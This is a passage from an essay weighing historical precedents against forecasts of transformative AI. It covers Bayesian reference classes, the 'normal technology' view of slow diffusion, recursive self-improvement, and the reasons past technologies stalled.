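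Brooks republished the column in 2025 with a commentary. He now thinks he overstated what the professor, Bernard Widrow, had written. Widrow's paper said that people would teach the new machines "with the language of men", and Brooks had taken that to mean English. Widrow's machine had 102 adjustable weights, and he planned one with 1,500. Brooks says a system that could do what Widrow described needed more than a billion times as many weights, along with decades of research by thousands of people. He calls the prediction "directionally right" but unwarranted when Widrow made it.

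The second premise is therefore true, but it does not establish which heralded technologies AI most resembles. Widrow's machine was like Drexler's assemblers, because nobody yet knew a method that would achieve what Widrow wanted. Current AI systems already work and have many paying customers, so they are closer to nuclear power in 1960. History best supports doubting whether they will bring as much change as their makers say.

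Fisher and Severini think that people who expect AI to transform society carry a heavy burden of argument. That seems right for anyone who claims that AI will spread faster than every earlier technology. But skeptics who expect little to change by 2040 need evidence too.

### What the choice of reference class does

Bayes' rule shows how much a starting point matters. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

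new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose one person compares AI with ordinary heralded technologies and starts with a 16 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive by some date. Another compares it with predicted economic revolutions and starts at 2 percent. Both then see evidence, such as rapid progress on difficult tests, that is five times likelier if the technology is coming by that date:

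- From 16 percent: 0.16 ÷ 0.84 × 5 ≈ 0.95, which is a chance of 49 percent
- From 2 percent: 0.02 ÷ 0.98 × 5 ≈ 0.10, which is a chance of 9 percent

The 16 percent, the 2 percent and the factor of five are illustrative values that nobody has measured, so neither result is an estimate of when AI will arrive. Two people can agree about the evidence and still reach very different conclusions. To reach 49 percent, the person who starts at 2 percent would need evidence that is about 47 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false.

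People also disagree about the strength of the evidence:

| Starting chance | Evidence 1.5 times likelier | 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 9% | 29% |
| 16% | 22% | 49% | 79% |

A skeptic can argue that test scores would rise quickly even if AI were going to disappoint, which would put the factor close to 1. Someone who chooses a favourable reference class because AI already works would also be double counting if they then used that fact as fresh evidence.

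### Capability first, slow diffusion afterwards

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed: inventing new methods, developing useful products, deciding to use them, and changing organisations and laws so that people can benefit from them.

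Electricity is their main precedent. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by putting electric motors into old buildings. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant new ways of training and managing workers.

Learning from experience can be slow too. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only a few hours because it could play against itself and lose without harm. Driverless cars needed over two decades because their mistakes could kill people, which meant companies could expand their tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever mistakes can have serious consequences, and they add that much of what workers know is not written down for a machine to learn.

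Slow productivity growth so far is weaker evidence against near-term transformative AI than it may appear. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect fast diffusion reply that a lag is normal even for technologies that later prove transformative. The lag is therefore about equally likely whether or not AI will eventually transform the economy. Those who expect fast diffusion also argue that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity, and that a sufficiently capable system could learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems.

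Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that rapid release does not mean rapid use. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This partly supports the other side, because a product change quickly removed a barrier that had looked like human habit.

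Their view is hard to test in the short run. They say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less sympathetic. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025 but decline to predict what 2035 or 2045 will look like.

### AI that speeds up its own research

Some people think AI is not comparable to earlier technologies, such as fusion reactors, because it can help build its successor. If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, progress might speed up so much that past delays would be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

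Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that full self-improvement is not inevitable and that "we are not there yet." In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* likewise reported that people were still involved, though design cycles were getting shorter.

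Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Suppose programming is half the work of AI research and becomes eight times faster, while everything else stays the same. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

If programming is 90 percent of the work, the factor is 4.7. Experiments, chips and decisions about what to try next soon limit progress. The figure also comes from a company with an interest in impressing investors, and writing more code does not always improve its quality.

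In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automation at the leading American companies would accelerate that year. It also predicted that within a year or two their effective workforces would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and later hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. The workforce forecast will be hard to score unless someone defines how much work counts as one worker. The paper also considers a slower scenario in which research speeds up a great deal but most of the public doesn't notice, and pundits complain about empty promises.

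Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was far from recursive self-improvement. They also don't think it would lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot remove outside obstacles, such as the need for real-world trials, by improving its own design. But in a footnote to their guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

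Drexler's assemblers also seemed to be an exception to the historical pattern because they were supposed to copy themselves, but nobody built one. The argument is stronger for AI because AI systems already do some of the work of developing AI, though they are still far from doing all of it.

### Checking AI against the causes of stalling

Earlier technologies stalled for recognisable reasons. Some of these apply to AI in late 2026, and others do not.

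The lack of a working method, which stopped machine intelligence in the 1960s, is a much smaller problem today. In May an early version of Claude Mythos nearly reached the METR time horizon that experts had forecast for the end of the year. This is good evidence against an imminent technical stall, at least in software, but progress could still stall later if it requires an idea that researchers don't yet have. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI researchers crowd around popular methods, as the field did when it neglected neural networks for decades.

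Cost is harder to judge. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the gap in 2026 between the best models and those anyone can download or rent was at most a few months. This close competition should push prices down, but a model that improves by doing more computation on each task can also become more expensive to use. Waymo's losses show that a working AI product can still cost more than it earns.

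Electricity and chips are AI's most important complements, and the evidence on them suggests delay. Technology companies have agreed to buy power from a fusion plant and small reactors that do not exist yet, a risk they would have little reason to take if they had plenty of cheap power. Reactors due in 2035 would come too late to help build transformative AI by 2030. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips, though this may slow other countries more than it slows the leading American companies.

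Reliability is another likely cause of delay. Hospitals used a tool from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, partly because its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. More recently, Waymo suspended freeway rides in November. Safety failures can also end a business. Cruise, once a major rival of Waymo, lost its licence and later closed.

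Regulation slows some uses of AI much more than it slows the development of new models. American regulators supervise medical devices, and European law puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had seen no concrete action by the American federal government, even on measures that people who disagree about AI all support, such as audits and transparency. A serious accident could change that quickly, as it did for EHang's air taxis.

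Demand and funding do not currently look like obstacles. AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. Fisher and Severini add that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. This pressure attracts money that fusion researchers never had. However, customers may not end up covering the full cost, as Concorde's never did.

Many people use generative AI, but only for a small share of their work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, and it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In the same study, the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 percent more productive. At that rate, a 10 percent rise in productivity would require people to use AI for 40 percent of all working hours. These figures are two years old, and current systems can do much more,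 so both the hours and the gain per hour have probably risen.

By mid-2026, the economy as a whole still showed little sign of a transformation. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan answer, noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This is strong evidence that a transformation had not happened yet, but weak evidence about whether one will happen in the 2030s.

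### Arrival, date and transformation

The historical record gives the least support to the claim that very capable AI will never arrive. Many late technologies eventually worked, and experts who called something impossible were wrong fairly often. Few serious skeptics now say that such AI will never arrive. *Lab vs. Life* repeats a common observation that slow timelines "ain't what they used to be", and the skeptics in the 2023 debate gave AI a 90 percent chance of outperforming people at most economically relevant work by 2100.

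History gives reason to doubt a particular date, especially one from a company that is raising money. The founders of AI and the planners of fusion power made predictions that were decades too early. But AI has mostly reached test scores sooner than recent forecasts predicted, so adding 20 years to every prediction would be a mistake. The evidence better supports widening the range of dates in both directions.

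The skeptics' best precedents concern the third claim, that AI will quickly transform the economy once it arrives. Forecasts on this question, including the skeptics', also deserve the least confidence. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. A recent example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that he mostly got the social effects wrong, which he has conceded.

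Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it is near only if capable systems arrive soon and then transform the economy quickly. To use illustrative numbers again, if there is a 60 percent chance that capable systems arrive by 2035, and a 40 percent chance that such systems would transform the economy within ten years, the chance of both is 24 percent. A person could reasonably accept the 60 percent and still doubt that the economy will be transformed by 2045.

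Slow diffusion would not delay every effect. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on an AI system, but a criminal can use one to break into the hospital's computers without doing either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and base their hopes of limiting misuse on stronger defences, not on slow adoption.
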